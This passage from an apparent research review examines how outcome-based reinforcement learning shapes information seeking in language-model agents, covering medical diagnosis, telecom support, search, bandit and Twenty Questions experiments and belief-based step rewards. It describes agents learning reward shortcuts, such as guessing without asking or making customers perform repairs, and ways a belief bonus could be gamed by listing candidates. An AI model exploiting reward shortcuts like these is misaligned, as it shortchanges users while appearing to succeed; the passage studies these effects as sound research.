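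It is unclear which trained model this was. Zou and colleagues say only that it was trained with outcome-based reinforcement learning, and 61.00% doesn't match their main results for plain PPO on MediQ, which are 50.50% for Qwen2.5-7B and 63.50% for Llama-3.1-8B. The closest figure is 61.25%, for Qwen2.5-7B trained with AReW, their method of adding step-level hints. The starting accuracy of 41.25% doesn't match either untrained model (39.00% and 35.25%). The test may have used a different run, checkpoint or algorithm. If the agent was trained with AReW, the result would mean that it made little use of the replies even after the training meant to correct this.

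The drop in reliance is also statistically uncertain. All four accuracies are multiples of 0.25%, which suggests a test set of 400 cases. The two losses differ by 5.25 points, and if the four results were independent, that difference would have a standard error of almost 5 points. The real uncertainty is probably smaller because the agents presumably faced the same cases each time, but one such comparison is still weak evidence. The 25-point rise in accuracy without replies, however, is far too large to be due to chance.

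The smaller loss also has more favourable explanations. An untrained agent may change its guess for no reason after a series of "Unknown" replies. Learning to ignore empty replies would make the loss smaller without making the agent worse at using informative ones. An agent whose first guess is right more often should also change it less often. A further test could give the agent one decisive fact that contradicts its first guess and check whether it changes its answer.

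An agent could do better on this task than by guessing. Zou and colleagues don't penalize questions, and their prompt makes the agent ask one every other round, so the agent gains nothing by asking a poor one. Qwen2.5-7B reached 61.25% with AReW, nearly 11 points more than with plain PPO, so a better policy was available under the same final reward. The patient's record also contains useful information. In the original benchmark, Li and colleagues' best question-asking system, which estimated its own confidence before deciding whether to ask, was still 10.3% less accurate than a model with the complete record. The medical result therefore seems to combine both problems, since the task rewards guessing and training also failed to find a better strategy.

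### Letting the customer do the repairs

Zou and colleagues describe another shortcut in a telecom customer-service task. They trained Qwen2.5-14B as the agent, with GPT-4o playing the user. The agent could use its own tools or tell the user what to do. When trained with plain PPO, it learned to have the user make the repairs and used its own tools less.

If restarting a phone or resetting its network settings fixes enough of the problems, the agent can earn reward by suggesting these steps to everyone, without ever finding out what was wrong. A reward based only on the final result also doesn't fall when the agent takes up more of the user's time.

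In this case, the agent settled on a shortcut that worked some of the time, although a better strategy for earning the reward was available. After 70 training steps, plain PPO scored 0.20, compared with 0.50 for AReW. It's less clear how much the agent's information seeking declined, because tool use is only a rough measure of what the agent learned about the problem. Some tools change settings instead of looking anything up, and asking a user to try a repair can reveal the fault.

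### How rare behaviour stays rare

A shortcut is hard to unlearn because the agent trains on its own samples. If it asks a question in fewer rollouts, training has fewer chances to reinforce asking it.

The table covers a single choice between asking and not asking, where asking has a constant positive benefit. It shows how often a group of eight rollouts contains at least one that asks. The last column gives the time gradient ascent takes to raise the probability of asking to 50%, relative to the time it takes when starting from 10%. This column assumes exact gradients, so it leaves out the extra delay from noise.

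| Chance of asking | Groups of eight in which some rollout asks | Relative time to reach 50% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 57% | 1 |
| 1% | 7.7% | 8 |
| 0.1% | 0.8% | 76 |

An agent that correctly learns not to ask on one set of tasks can then fail to learn to ask on the next. Suppose it trains on familiar cases, where asking lowers the expected reward by 0.05, until it asks in only one of every thousand rollouts. If training then moves to unfamiliar cases, asking raises the expected reward by 0.35, but more than 99% of the agent's groups contain no rollout where it asks, and so no evidence of this benefit.

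A behaviour can also become rare even if it never lowers the reward. If asking makes no difference to the reward, the average update to the probability of asking is zero, but each batch still raises or lowers it by chance. These changes are largest when the agent asks about half the time and shrink as the probability nears zero or one. The probability therefore tends to drift towards one extreme and stay there for a long time.

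Several studies report that models' behaviour becomes less varied during training, but most did not measure information seeking. In *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen2.5-7B on mathematics with GRPO. Training raised pass@k for small $k$, but for large $k$ the trained model could do worse than the original. When they added a bonus for responses whose internal representations differed from the others in the group, pass@80 on a set of competition problems matched pass@256 after plain GRPO. These results are evidence about variety between attempts at tasks where the model had nothing to look up.

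In *RAGEN*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) found a similar narrowing in agents. They trained 0.5-billion-parameter Qwen2.5 models on a betting game and two grid puzzles, and a 3-billion-parameter version on a shopping site. In the betting game, the model at first reasoned about its options in varied ways but later repeated the same phrases, a pattern they call the "Echo Trap". In one PPO run on a puzzle, the spread of rewards between rollouts fell sharply at about step 40, and average reward collapsed at about step 90.

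A falling spread is not necessarily a problem, though, because the agent's performance at step 40 was close to the best possible, and rollouts that all succeed have no spread. Wang and colleagues tracked the variety of outputs and rewards, but not what information the agents found.

*When Instinct Guides and Insight Grounds* (Zhang and Zhang, 2026) examines variety in the actions themselves, using Qwen2.5 models with 1.5 and 7 billion parameters trained on ALFWorld (the household simulation) and WebShop (online shopping). The models chose actions less randomly when they wrote out their reasoning first, which Zhang and Zhang call "Exploration Contraction". With GRPO, removing the reasoning raised success in ALFWorld from 72.8% to 83.6% for the smaller model and from 77.6% to 86.8% for the larger one. With PPO, the smaller model did slightly worse without reasoning in both environments.

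They suggest that the model often commits to an action while reasoning, so it tries fewer alternatives during training. To counter this, they have the model act before it reasons in the first stage of training, then restore the usual order. This raised GRPO's success rate in ALFWorld from 73% to 83% for the smaller model and from 78% to 86% for the larger one.

However, lower entropy after reasoning is partly to be expected. Once the model has written that it will open the fridge, its next action is nearly certain, but in another rollout it may decide to open the cupboard. Actions can therefore still vary widely between rollouts even when each one is predictable from the reasoning before it. More varied actions might also reveal more of the household, but Zhang and Zhang did not measure this.

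High variety doesn't show that an agent is using information either. In *RAGEN-2*, Wang and colleagues split the variety of a model's reasoning into two parts:

$$H(Z)=I(X;Z)+H(Z\mid X)$$

$Z$ is the reasoning and $X$ is everything the model has seen so far, including earlier observations. $H(Z\mid X)$ is the variety of reasoning for the same input, which ordinary entropy measures track. The mutual information, $I(X;Z)$, measures how much the reasoning depends on the input. A model can keep $H(Z\mid X)$ high while $I(X;Z)$ falls towards zero, so that it writes varied reasoning that has little to do with the input. This is called "template collapse".

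One of their tests checks whether a piece of reasoning fits the input that produced it better than it fits the other inputs in the batch. With 64 inputs, reasoning that doesn't depend on its input would pass 1.6% of the time. A related estimate of mutual information correlated with final performance at +0.39, while entropy measures correlated at −0.11 to −0.14. This approach is closer to measuring whether an agent uses information, but the input $X$ includes the task description as well as the replies. A medical agent that reasons carefully about the opening description and ignores the patient's replies could still score well.

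### Committing too early

In *Failing to Explore*, JafariRaviz, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) measured information seeking within a single attempt. In their HillSearch task, a model looks for the highest point of a hidden curve by choosing positions and learning the height at each one. The curve has many moderate peaks and one tall, narrow one. In TreeSearch, the model explores branches with hidden rewards. Some branches look good at first but barely improve, while others start low and end high. In MaxSatSearch, the model sets true-or-false variables and learns how many hidden conditions the settings satisfy.

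The score is the best result found within a fixed number of queries. Queries cost nothing until the budget runs out, so settling early has no advantage. For comparison, the researchers wrote simple programs that mix exploring with following up good results. The HillSearch program spends 80% of its queries on points spread across the whole range and the rest near the best point so far. These are the scores with 36 queries, where 1 is the best possible:

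| | HillSearch | TreeSearch | MaxSatSearch |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.30 | 0.71 | 0.38 |
| GPT-5 | 0.85 | 0.58 | 0.68 |
| Simple program | 0.94 | 0.94 | 0.77 |

The table covers one instance of each task, but tests on 50 instances showed the same overall pattern. In the unsuccessful attempts that the researchers examined, Qwen2.5-7B made most of its HillSearch queries around an early peak. In TreeSearch, it followed a branch to the end even when the branch was poor.

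Splitting the same budget between several independent attempts and keeping the best result improved the scores. JafariRaviz and colleagues prove that this can't help an agent that already explores optimally on these tasks, so the models were exploring poorly within each attempt. The gain also shows that a model's attempts can differ in useful ways even when each one commits too early.

These experiments don't show that reinforcement learning causes early commitment, because the researchers tested existing models, including GPT-5, which newer models have since surpassed, without comparing them before and after training. Ye and colleagues did make that comparison and found that agents trained only on tasks discovered less of their surroundings. Part of that decline could be a correct response to the reward, since an agent that has to fetch a mug gets no extra reward for checking every drawer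 in the house.

### Making guessing unprofitable

If the tasks are the problem, one remedy is to choose tasks that the agent can't solve without seeking information. *Dr. Free* (2026) does this for search agents by training a second model to write the questions. Each question's score is the likelihood of the correct answer given all the intended evidence, minus the highest likelihood of that answer given any shortcut. For a question that needs one search, the shortcut is to answer from memory. For a question that needs several, the shortcuts also include ways to reach the answer without combining the passages.

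A question about a film director's nationality would score poorly if the model already knew the answer or if the page about the film mentioned it. Scoring questions this way directly raises the value of searching, but it rules out only the shortcuts the method checks for.

A task may also stop requiring a search during training, because an agent that sees the same questions repeatedly may memorise the answers. Researchers could detect this by repeating the "Unknown" test throughout a run and checking whether accuracy without replies rises.

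## Where final rewards have improved information seeking

Some experiments suggest that final rewards can improve information seeking. Training on final rewards has enabled a search agent to answer questions it had never answered before, and reinforcement learning has led models to try more options in simple gambling tasks. The strongest systems of late 2026 also explore unfamiliar games about as efficiently as people do. How strongly these results count against decoupling depends on whether the training used only a final reward and whether anyone measured information seeking as well as success.

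### Questions that need two searches

Zhai and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B on 200 questions from HotPotQA, a dataset of questions about Wikipedia articles. Half were comparison questions, which need two searches that the agent can plan from the start. The rest were bridge questions, like the one about the film director's nationality, where the second search depends on the result of the first. The reward was 1 if the final answer matched the reference answer and 0 otherwise, and GRPO compared eight rollouts per question. They also fine-tuned a second copy of the model on expert transcripts for the same 200 questions.

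Their measure, PASS@(k,T), is pass@k with each attempt limited to $T$ rounds of search. They drew 64 rollouts for each question and each $T$, so with $k=64$ the score is the share of questions that the agent solved at least once. The table shows how many of the 100 test questions of each type the agent solved at least once with up to five searches. The mathematics problems are a control, since the agent had no tool for them and the training data contained no mathematics.

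| | Base model | Supervised fine-tuning | Reinforcement learning | Gained and lost by reinforcement learning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | 84 | 89 | 84 | 3 gained, 3 lost |
| Comparison questions | 82 | 85 | 86 | 5 gained, 1 lost |
| Bridge questions | 77 | 73 | 81 | 5 gained, 1 lost |

Zhai and colleagues conclude that outcome rewards expanded what the agent could do on bridge questions. On a single attempt, the trained agent did slightly worse than the base model (33.5% against 36.3%), but it pulled ahead at about four attempts, and its lead grew with more. Earlier work on mathematics had found the reverse, with trained models ahead at first and base models catching up. The single-attempt result is odd because GRPO rewards success on a single attempt.

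The counts are also small. The net gain of four bridge questions comes from five that became solved and one that became unsolved. If changes in either direction were equally likely, a split at least this uneven would happen about 22% of the time. Three mathematics problems also changed in each direction, although the training had nothing to do with mathematics, which gives some idea of the noise. A question that a model answers correctly 1% of the time has a 47% chance of being solved at least once in 64 attempts, so some questions will switch between solved and unsolved by luck. A checkpoint from step 850 of the same 1,000-step run solved 78 bridge questions, one more than the base model.

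The evidence for an advantage over supervised fine-tuning is stronger. The reinforcement-learned agent solved nine bridge questions that the fine-tuned agent never did, and never solved only one that the fine-tuned agent did. A split this uneven would occur by chance about 2% of the time. The fine-tuning demonstrations followed fixed templates, which may partly explain the difference. In 64 attempts per question, the fine-tuned agent produced only about 15 different sequences of queries, compared with 40 for the base model and 45 for the reinforcement-learned agent, so outcome rewards did not narrow the variety of searches here.

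### Better searches or better reading

The results for bridge questions don't show the agent's lead appearing when it can make more than one search. The lead should appear then if training had mainly taught the agent to chain searches.

| Searches allowed | Base, one attempt | Trained, one attempt | Base, 64 attempts | Trained, 64 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.1% | 1.7% | 3% | 9% |
| 1 | 30.7% | 27.2% | 67% | 71% |
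| 2 | 34.1% | 32.7% | 76% | 80% |
| 5 | 36.3% | 33.5% | 77% | 81% |

Over 64 attempts, the trained agent led by four questions with one, two or five searches, and by six with none. Two-thirds of the bridge questions could be solved with a single search, so most did not require a chain of searches. Both models gained little from more than two searches. The improvement therefore seems to come mostly from how the agent used the text in its context or its existing knowledge.

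Zhai and colleagues reach a similar conclusion by measuring the base model's perplexity on the trained agent's successful rollouts. Perplexity is higher when text is harder for the model to predict. It was 2.07 for the search queries and 3.08 for the reasoning and answers, and they infer that training changed the reasoning more than the searches. This evidence is weak on its own, because reasoning is usually harder to predict than a short query that repeats names from the question, so the gap may have existed before training.

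Zhai and colleagues also swapped searches between the base and trained models. They took the searches and results from one model's successful rollouts, removed the reasoning, and asked each model for an answer. The base model answered 10 of 77 questions correctly from its own searches and 12 of 81 from the trained model's. The trained model answered 11 of 77 correctly from the base model's searches and 12 of 81 from its own. Zhai and colleagues note that, if anything, this slightly favours the view that training improved the searches. But a difference of one or two answers is too small to settle the matter.

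Their reading of the five newly solved questions is more informative. In all five, the base model's first search found the linking name, but the model then rephrased the original question, wrote a query that was too specific, or picked out the wrong name. The trained agent's first search was nearly identical, but it copied the right name into its second search. Better use of the first result therefore led to a better second search or, in Zou and colleagues' terms, better belief tracking improved action selection.

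These findings partly support the decoupling claim, because outcome rewards again seem to have taught the agent more about using information than about finding it. They also limit the claim, because when each search builds on the last, an agent that reads better will also ask some better questions. The task left little room for better queries, since each search covered only ten paragraphs, two of them relevant. A better test would use a larger collection and count how often the agent finds the relevant paragraphs.

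Zhai and colleagues also trained a version with a bonus of 0.1 for retrieving a new set of pages, but a memory conflict on their shared computers stopped this run at step 700. It solved 78 bridge questions, gaining four and losing three relative to the base model. The run without the bonus solved 78 at step 850 and 81 when it finished, so the comparison doesn't show whether the bonus helped or hurt.

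### Search agents with larger gains

Other work reports much larger improvements in task performance. In *AgentGym-RL*, Xi, Huang and colleagues (2025) trained open models on web navigation, multi-step search, games, household tasks and science experiments, rewarding them only at the end of each attempt. Without first imitating expert examples, their 7-billion-parameter agents improved by an average of 33.65 points and matched or beat larger commercial models of the time such as OpenAI's o3.

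Xi and colleagues' training method limits the number of turns at first and raises the limit in stages. The agent first learns to complete easy tasks quickly, then gets enough turns to plan, reconsider and abandon shortcuts. They report that this makes training less likely to collapse when rollouts are long. Longer rollouts also give the agent more chances to look for information, but we can't tell from a higher success rate whether it used them well.

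Some of the gain in experiments like these may come simply from learning to operate a search tool. Wu and colleagues tested their travel-planning agents on seven sets of factual questions, with a Wikipedia search engine as the only tool. They compared the agents with Search-R1, which uses outcome rewards to train models specifically to answer questions by searching. All the models belong to the Qwen2.5 family.

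| Average accuracy on seven question sets | 1.5B | 3B | 7B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 8.6% | 13.4% | 18.1% |
| Search-R1 | 25.0% | 32.5% | 38.5% |
| Imitation of travel planning | 11.5% | 30.7% | 41.9% |
| Imitation, then a success-only reward for travel planning | 21.8% | 31.6% | 38.7% |

Search-R1 more than doubled accuracy at every model size. But training models to imitate about 1,200 travel-planning rollouts, with no practice on factual questions, brought the 3B model close to Search-R1's accuracy and the 7B model above it. At these two sizes, much of what models learn from Search-R1 may be how to call a tool and read its output.

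The 1.5B model is better evidence for final rewards. Imitation alone barely helped it, but adding a reward given only for successful travel plans nearly doubled its accuracy on a different kind of task. Some of what it learned about gathering and using information apparently carried over. The same reward raised the 3B model's accuracy by less than a point and lowered the 7B model's by about three points.

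### Larger models need less help with exploration

Wu and colleagues also tested whether methods for exploration during training raise success on TravelPlanner. They compared plain GRPO with DAPO, which drops groups whose rollouts all get the same reward, and with ARPO, which starts extra rollouts at points where the model's next-token predictions become less certain.

| Success on test cases | GRPO | DAPO | ARPO |
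|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5B | 30.1% | 36.9% | 37.5% |
| 3B | 48.2% | 45.6% | 47.5% |
| 7B | 62.8% | 58.4% | 58.3% |

Both methods added about seven points at 1.5B. At 7B, plain GRPO led by more than four points, and ARPO needed about 50% more computing time. With 1,000 test cases, each difference has a standard error of roughly two points, not counting variation between training runs. The advantage at 1.5B is therefore fairly clear, and the disadvantage at 7B is less so.

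The reward also differed by model size. The 1.5B and 3B models were rewarded for satisfying whole groups of constraints, while the 7B model was also rewarded for satisfying individual ones. This complicates the comparison between 3B and 7B, but it can't explain why the advantage had already disappeared at 3B.

A likely reason is that larger models started out succeeding more often. If every task were equally hard, the models' success rates after imitation would mean that all eight rollouts in a group failed about 56% of the time at 1.5B, 35% at 3B and 17% at 7B. The smallest model therefore had the most to gain from methods that find or keep mixed groups. Wu and colleagues did not test models above 7B or measure the quality of the agents' searches. Their result suggests that lack of variety between rollouts becomes less of an obstacle as models grow, but it doesn't show that larger models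 learn to seek information better.

### Trying more options in bandit tasks

Exploration within an attempt is easier to measure in a bandit task. The agent faces a row of buttons, each giving random rewards around its own hidden average. To get the most reward over 50 presses, it has to try enough buttons to find a good one and then mostly keep pressing it. In *LLMs are Greedy Agents*, Schmied, Bornschein and colleagues (2026) used this task to study Google's Gemma 2 models. They measured *action coverage*, the share of buttons the agent presses at least once.

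The untrained models settled on a button too early. With ten buttons, the 2-billion-parameter model tried 40% of them on average, and the 9- and 27-billion-parameter models tried about 65%. Schmied and colleagues then trained the two smaller models on the payouts and tested them on bandits they had not seen. Compared with always pressing the best button, both models lost less money than they had before training. After 30,000 updates, the share of buttons the 2B model tried had risen by about 12 percentage points, even though the training included no bonus for exploring.

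Coverage was lower after 10,000 updates than at the start, and only later rose above its original level. Someone who stopped the experiment at 10,000 updates would have reported that reinforcement learning reduces exploration. The runs in which Zou and colleagues found flat question quality lasted 200 steps. The two kinds of update are not directly comparable, but a measure that is flat or falling early in training may still rise later.

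Every button press in this experiment brought a payout that the agent could see, and training credited each press with all the payouts from that point on, so the reward was not sparse. The agent still had to learn from a delayed benefit, because an untried button tends to give a smaller payout than the best one found so far, and trying it is worthwhile only if the agent can later exploit a good discovery. The result shows that ordinary task rewards can teach exploration, but not that a single score after 50 presses would do so. A simple follow-up would be to give the training algorithm only the total payout, after the last press, while still showing the agent each payout.

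The models were much better at using information than at collecting it. When Schmied and colleagues made them try every button once at the start, performance improved greatly. The 27B model could work out which button a standard exploration algorithm would choose, and its calculations were correct 87% of the time. Yet even when it had the right answer, it often failed to act on it, and in 64% of these cases it pressed the most promising button among those it had already tried.

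Training on payouts alone improved exploration, but rewarding exploration directly improved it more. Coverage reached 50% with payouts alone and 70% with an extra reward of 1 for each new button tried.

### Current systems in unfamiliar worlds

Newer and larger models show that poor exploration is not a fixed limitation of language models. *ExplorationBench* (Zhang, Xiang and colleagues, 2026) tested ten recent systems in two artificial worlds whose rules contradict their manuals. One world, AlienCode, is a small programming language with 31 hidden rules. For example, it alters every whole number, so a command to print 100 prints 127. Each system writes test programs over four rounds and sees their output, then solves 70 new tasks without access to the language.

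Before exploring, no system solved more than 15.7% of the AlienCode tasks. After exploring, seven of the ten systems solved more than 60%, and Claude Opus 5 solved 89.0%. When given extra turns without feedback, no system solved more than 11.0%, so the systems could not have worked out the rules by thinking alone.

These scores are each system's best of three runs, and the runs varied widely. Kimi K3 scored 79.0% on one and 5.7% on another. Only three systems average above 60% across their three runs. The systems can explore well, but most don't do so reliably.

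The benchmark also tests whether it matters who chooses the experiments. When systems received the test programs from their own best runs, one after another, their median score was 41.2%, compared with 67.4% for the best runs. *ExplorationBench* attributes the gap to the benefit of designing one's own experiments, but much of it could be due to selecting lucky runs, because one replay is compared with the best of three original runs. The median of the systems' three-run averages is 43.0%, barely above the replay score. Which experiments are run clearly matters, since the median was only 5.7% with randomly generated programs.

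Finding a rule and using it were again separate skills. Systems that had correctly stated every rule an AlienCode task required still solved the task only 73.4% of the time. In AlienLogic, the second world, the systems had to discover altered rules of proof. They scored at least 95.7% when told the rules and at most 81.0% after exploring for themselves, so the main obstacle there was finding the rules.

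ARC-AGI-3 poses a similar challenge with simple turn-based games that have no instructions or stated goal. Its score compares the number of actions an agent needs with the number first-time human players need, so aimless exploration lowers it. *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public* (Zeng, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the best verified scores as 0.51% in March 2026 and 7.78% in July. By November, ARC Prize, which runs the benchmark, had reported scores of 100% for GPT-6.2, 99.09% for a version of Gemini 4 and 97.72% for Claude Fable 5.2. Smaller models such as Claude Haiku 5.5 remained below 6%.

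The latest systems also explore efficiently. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, published in September, the model used fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels.

These scores depend heavily on the software around the model. In Faisal (2026), *ARC Prize 2026*, GPT-6.2 Astra scores 100% when it can keep its reasoning from one move to the next, but 70.3% in the standard set-up, where it keeps only notes. Claude Fable 5.2 leads in the standard set-up with 81.2%. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), keeping earlier reasoning and condensing long histories tripled the score of an older model, GPT-5.6. Zeng and colleagues reached about 99% on the public games by having existing models write each game's rules as a program and test it against what the models saw.

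None of these changes altered the models' weights. An agent can therefore explore badly because it loses track of what it has learned, even if its training taught it to choose good actions. The scores are also weak evidence about the effect of final rewards, because they come from finished systems that were not compared with otherwise identical versions trained without final rewards. They do show that some models produced by modern training can explore efficiently.

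### What the successes have in common

The successful cases suggest conditions under which final rewards are more likely to improve information seeking. These conditions are hypotheses, because the experiments differ in their models, algorithms and measures.

For final rewards to improve information seeking, the task has to be hard to solve without new information. On bridge questions, the base model's single-attempt success rate was 1.1% without searching and 36.3% with up to five searches. In the medical test, the patient's replies helped much less: the untrained model lost only about 11 points when every reply was "Unknown". But this condition isn't enough. In preference estimation, the agent can learn the user's tastes only by asking, yet its questions did not improve.

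The preference agent may have failed because it couldn't use the answers well. It had to turn a series of choices between films into numerical weights, which is harder than copying a name from a page or noticing which button has given the most reward. If the credit a question earns depends on how well the agent uses the answer, good questions should earn more credit in the easier tasks. The bandit models fit this prediction, since they did well once they had tried every button.

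Feedback during the attempt also seems to help. A button's payout or a program's output can show the agent that its expectation was wrong while it can still change course. A patient's reply adds a fact but doesn't show whether another question would have been more useful. The bandit experiments used the payout as both feedback to the agent and the training reward, so they don't show which role mattered more.

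Finally, the agent has to succeed often enough for training to have something to reinforce. Wu and colleagues trained their 3B model on travel tasks of different difficulty, using a reward that gave partial credit at first and later counted only complete success. Training on hard tasks alone brought its success rate to 25.9%, compared with 45.3% for easy tasks alone and 49.9% for a mixture. They call the hard-only result a collapse, although it is still about twice the model's 12.2% success rate before reinforcement learning.

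Rare success can't fully explain decoupling, however. Qwen2.5-7B started preference estimation with a 15.0% success rate, while Wu and colleagues' 3B model started at 12.2% and reached 46.6% with a success-only reward. Qwen2.5-7B succeeded often enough for training to raise its score, but its questions didn't improve.

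## Rewarding each step for the information it brings

If a final reward doesn't indicate which of an agent's questions helped, training can reward each question for what the reply revealed. This is hard to measure across thousands of rollouts without having people read them. The right answer is available during training, so most of the methods below use a language model to calculate how probable that answer is. A question counts as useful if the reply raises that probability.

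### Measuring belief in the right answer

In *Intrinsic Credit Assignment for Long Horizon Interaction*, Auzina, Strüber and colleagues (2026) call their version of this idea ΔBelief-RL. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7 and 4 billion parameters on Twenty Questions, where the agent has up to 20 yes-or-no questions to identify a secret word. A larger model, Qwen3-14B, answers the questions, and the agent gets no list of candidate words.

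After each reply, the training code gives the agent's model the conversation so far, followed by the words "Is the secret", and reads off the probability that the model would continue with the secret word. If $b_t$ is this probability after turn $t$, the progress made in that turn is

$$\Delta_t=\log b_t-\log b_{t-1}$$

If a reply raises the probability of "honeycrisp" from 0.001 to 0.004, for example, the change is log 4 ≈ 1.39. The logarithm suits this game because ruling out half of a set of equally likely words always earns log 2 ≈ 0.69, whether a million words remain or four. The measurement takes fairly little compute, since the model doesn't have to write anything and doesn't need a separate value function or judge.

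Auzina and colleagues tested the measure before training on it. At each turn, they sampled eight possible questions, simulated the reply to each and kept the question with the largest $\Delta_t$. This raised the success rate for models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters. An agent couldn't use this method in a real game, because it requires knowing the secret word. But the result shows that questions with a high $\Delta_t$ tend to lead to wins.

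In training, the reward for each turn is

$$r_t=r_{\text{end}}+\lambda\max(\Delta_t,0)+r_{\text{pen}}$$

The outcome reward $r_{\text{end}}$ is 2 for every turn of a winning game and 0 for every turn of a losing game. The weight $\lambda$ is 0.1 in the main runs. The penalties in $r_{\text{pen}}$ are 0.05 for each turn, 1 for a repeated question and 5 for an invalid one.

Instead of giving every turn in a rollout the same advantage, ΔBelief-RL compares each turn's reward with the rewards at the same turn in the other rollouts of the group:

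$$\hat A_{i,t}=\frac{r_{i,t}-\operatorname{mean}(r_{1,t},\dots,r_{G,t})}{\operatorname{std}(r_{1,t},\dots,r_{G,t})}$$

Suppose four rollouts all lose, and at turn 3 one question raises the log belief by 2 while the other three leave it unchanged. The belief bonuses are 0.2, 0, 0 and 0, so the good question gets an advantage of +1.73 and the others get −0.58. Plain GRPO would get no training signal from this group. Comparing questions from the same turn is rougher late in a game, because by turn 12 one agent may be choosing between kinds of apple while another is still asking whether the word is an object.

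Dividing by the standard deviation cancels out the weight $\lambda$ in this example, but $\lambda$ matters when the rollouts also differ in their results or penalties. Raw belief changes ranged from about −22 to 24, so the largest bonus for a single turn is about 2.4 with $\lambda=0.1$, slightly more than the reward for winning, and would be about 12 with $\lambda=0.5$. Training collapsed at weights of 0.5 and above, was stable at 0.05, and gave the best results at 0.1.

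### More wins, with mixed evidence about the questions

All the agents first imitated example games. The outcome-based version then used ordinary GRPO.

| Success on test words | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Before reinforcement learning | 9.97% | 13.34% |
| Outcome-based training | 16.54% | 24.36% |
| Belief reward | 24.80% | 33.72% |

Elsewhere in the paper, Auzina and colleagues give 35.65% for the 4B model with the belief reward, but either figure is far above the result of outcome-based training. The model also did better than DeepSeek-V3.2, which has about 670 billion parameters and won 14.35% of games. That comparison mostly shows the value of practice, because DeepSeek-V3.2 had no training on this game.

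Outcome-based training nearly doubled the 4B agent's success rate, but the probability the agent gave the secret word still rose about as slowly over the conversation as it had before reinforcement learning. This looks like decoupling, with two reservations. The outcome-trained agents repeated fewer questions as training went on, so their questions improved in at least one respect. Also, the probability given to the secret word depends on both the quality of the questions and the model's skill at using the replies.

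The 4B model's belief rose much faster with the belief reward, as expected, since training rewarded that rise directly. In the 1.7B model, neither kind of training visibly changed the belief updates, although the belief reward raised success by nearly 15 points. Something else must explain most of that gain, perhaps the faster drop in repeated questions under the belief reward.

ΔBelief-RL also differs from the outcome-based version in two ways: it adds a belief bonus and calculates advantages turn by turn. Part of its lead could therefore come from penalising a repeated question at the turn where it occurs instead of across the whole game.

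The belief-trained agent also outperformed the outcome-trained agent on tasks that neither had trained on. The table shows its lead on a single attempt.

| Lead in percentage points | 1.7B | 4B |
|---|---|---|
| Guess My City | 3.6 | 12.6 |
| Murder Mystery | 24.5 | 28.5 |
| Customer service | 5.1 | 11.1 |

On a fourth task, in which the agent asks about a user's preferences before giving advice, scores improved by up to 15%. The advantage in Twenty Questions also grew when Auzina and colleagues allowed 50 questions instead of 20, and it remained when they replaced the model that answers the questions with much larger ones. These results make it unlikely that the agents had merely learned the habits of one simulated user.

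In one customer-service example, a car shakes because of a worn engine mount. The belief-trained agent asked about the engine, the oil and the ignition, and named the mount in its tenth question. The outcome-trained agent kept asking about the car's make and model and never found the fault. The simulated customer made the task harder by calling the car a Honda in one reply and a Toyota in the next.

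The reward may have the side effect of favouring questions that list several candidates. In a game with the secret word "honeycrisp", both belief-trained agents won by naming it among two or three apples in a single question. The training code measures belief from a conversation that includes the agent's own questions, so mentioning a word probably raises the measured belief in it, whatever the reply.

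### When step rewards leave the best policy unchanged

A step reward can change what an agent ends up doing, not just how fast it learns. In 1999, Ng, Harada and Russell described a safe kind, *potential-based shaping*. It assigns every state a number called its potential, $\Phi$, and rewards each step with the change in potential. Without discounting, the step rewards in a rollout add up to

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1}\big[\Phi(s_{t+1})-\Phi(s_t)\big]=\Phi(s_T)-\Phi(s_0)$$

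because all the potentials in between cancel. If every rollout ends with a potential of 0, whatever answer the agent gives, the total is $-\Phi(s_0)$. The agent has no influence over where it starts, so every policy gains the same amount on average and the best policy remains the best.

Suppose the potential is the log of the agent's belief in the right answer, and it goes from −6 to −4, −5 and then −3 over three questions. The changes are +2, −1 and +2, so the agent earns 3 from its questions. Giving the final answer moves the potential from −3 to 0 and earns another 3, for a total of 6. If the potential had been −5 after the questions, the agent would have earned 1 from them and 5 from the final answer, which is also 6.

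ΔBelief-RL replaces negative changes with zero, so losses no longer offset gains. The same three questions earn 2 + 0 + 2 = 4, while a steady rise from −6 to −3 earns only 3. An agent can therefore earn more by reversing some of its progress and then recovering it than by making the same overall progress steadily.

Auzina and colleagues clipped negative changes because large ones could outweigh the outcome reward, and training went noticeably worse without clipping. Clipping also does no harm to a perfect reasoner in Twenty Questions. The secret word is consistent with every truthful reply, so a perfect reasoner's belief in it never falls. When the model's belief falls, either the model has misread a reply or the reply was wrong, so the fall may not mean the question was bad.

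Other parts of the method discourage deliberate wavering. Each turn carries a penalty of 0.05, so lowering the belief on one turn and restoring it on the next incurs a penalty of 0.10. The reward for the recovery is 0.1 times the increase in log belief, so wavering yields a net gain only if that increase is larger than 1. The advantage at each turn also excludes later belief changes, so a question that lowers the belief gets no credit for the recovery. The number of questions per game fell during training, whereas deliberate wavering would have raised it.

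Omitting the final step, in which the potential returns to 0, can also cause excess searching, because the agent earns a reward for becoming more certain even when this can't change its answer. In the earlier example, a reply moves the probability of the leading diagnosis from 0.7 to either 0.9 or 0.5 but leaves the agent's choice unchanged. If the agent's beliefs are well calibrated, the reply still raises the log belief in the true diagnosis by at least 0.10 on average, so a belief reward encourages the agent to ask.

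Wu, Wang and Yao (2026), in *What Algorithm Can Transformers Learn in Closed-Loop Interaction?*, state the general condition. At every point in a rollout, each action that maximises the total step reward still to come must also maximise the final outcome. If a worse action maximises that total at even one point, an agent that follows the step reward perfectly can end up with a worse outcome. They warn in particular against scoring an action from the latest observation alone, because earlier evidence can change what the action is worth.

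Potential-based shaping meets this condition, so it can help with poor credit assignment but not with a task where guessing from the opening description earns the most.

### Choosing whose belief to measure

ΔBelief-RL uses the agent's own belief to set the bonus, so it doesn't fully prevent self-locking. If the medical agent learns that the patient takes isoniazid and ignores it, the probability it assigns to the right diagnosis won't change, and it will get no bonus for the question. The problem is milder than with a final reward, though, because the agent gets some bonus for a small shift in belief toward the right diagnosis, even if it still gives the wrong one.

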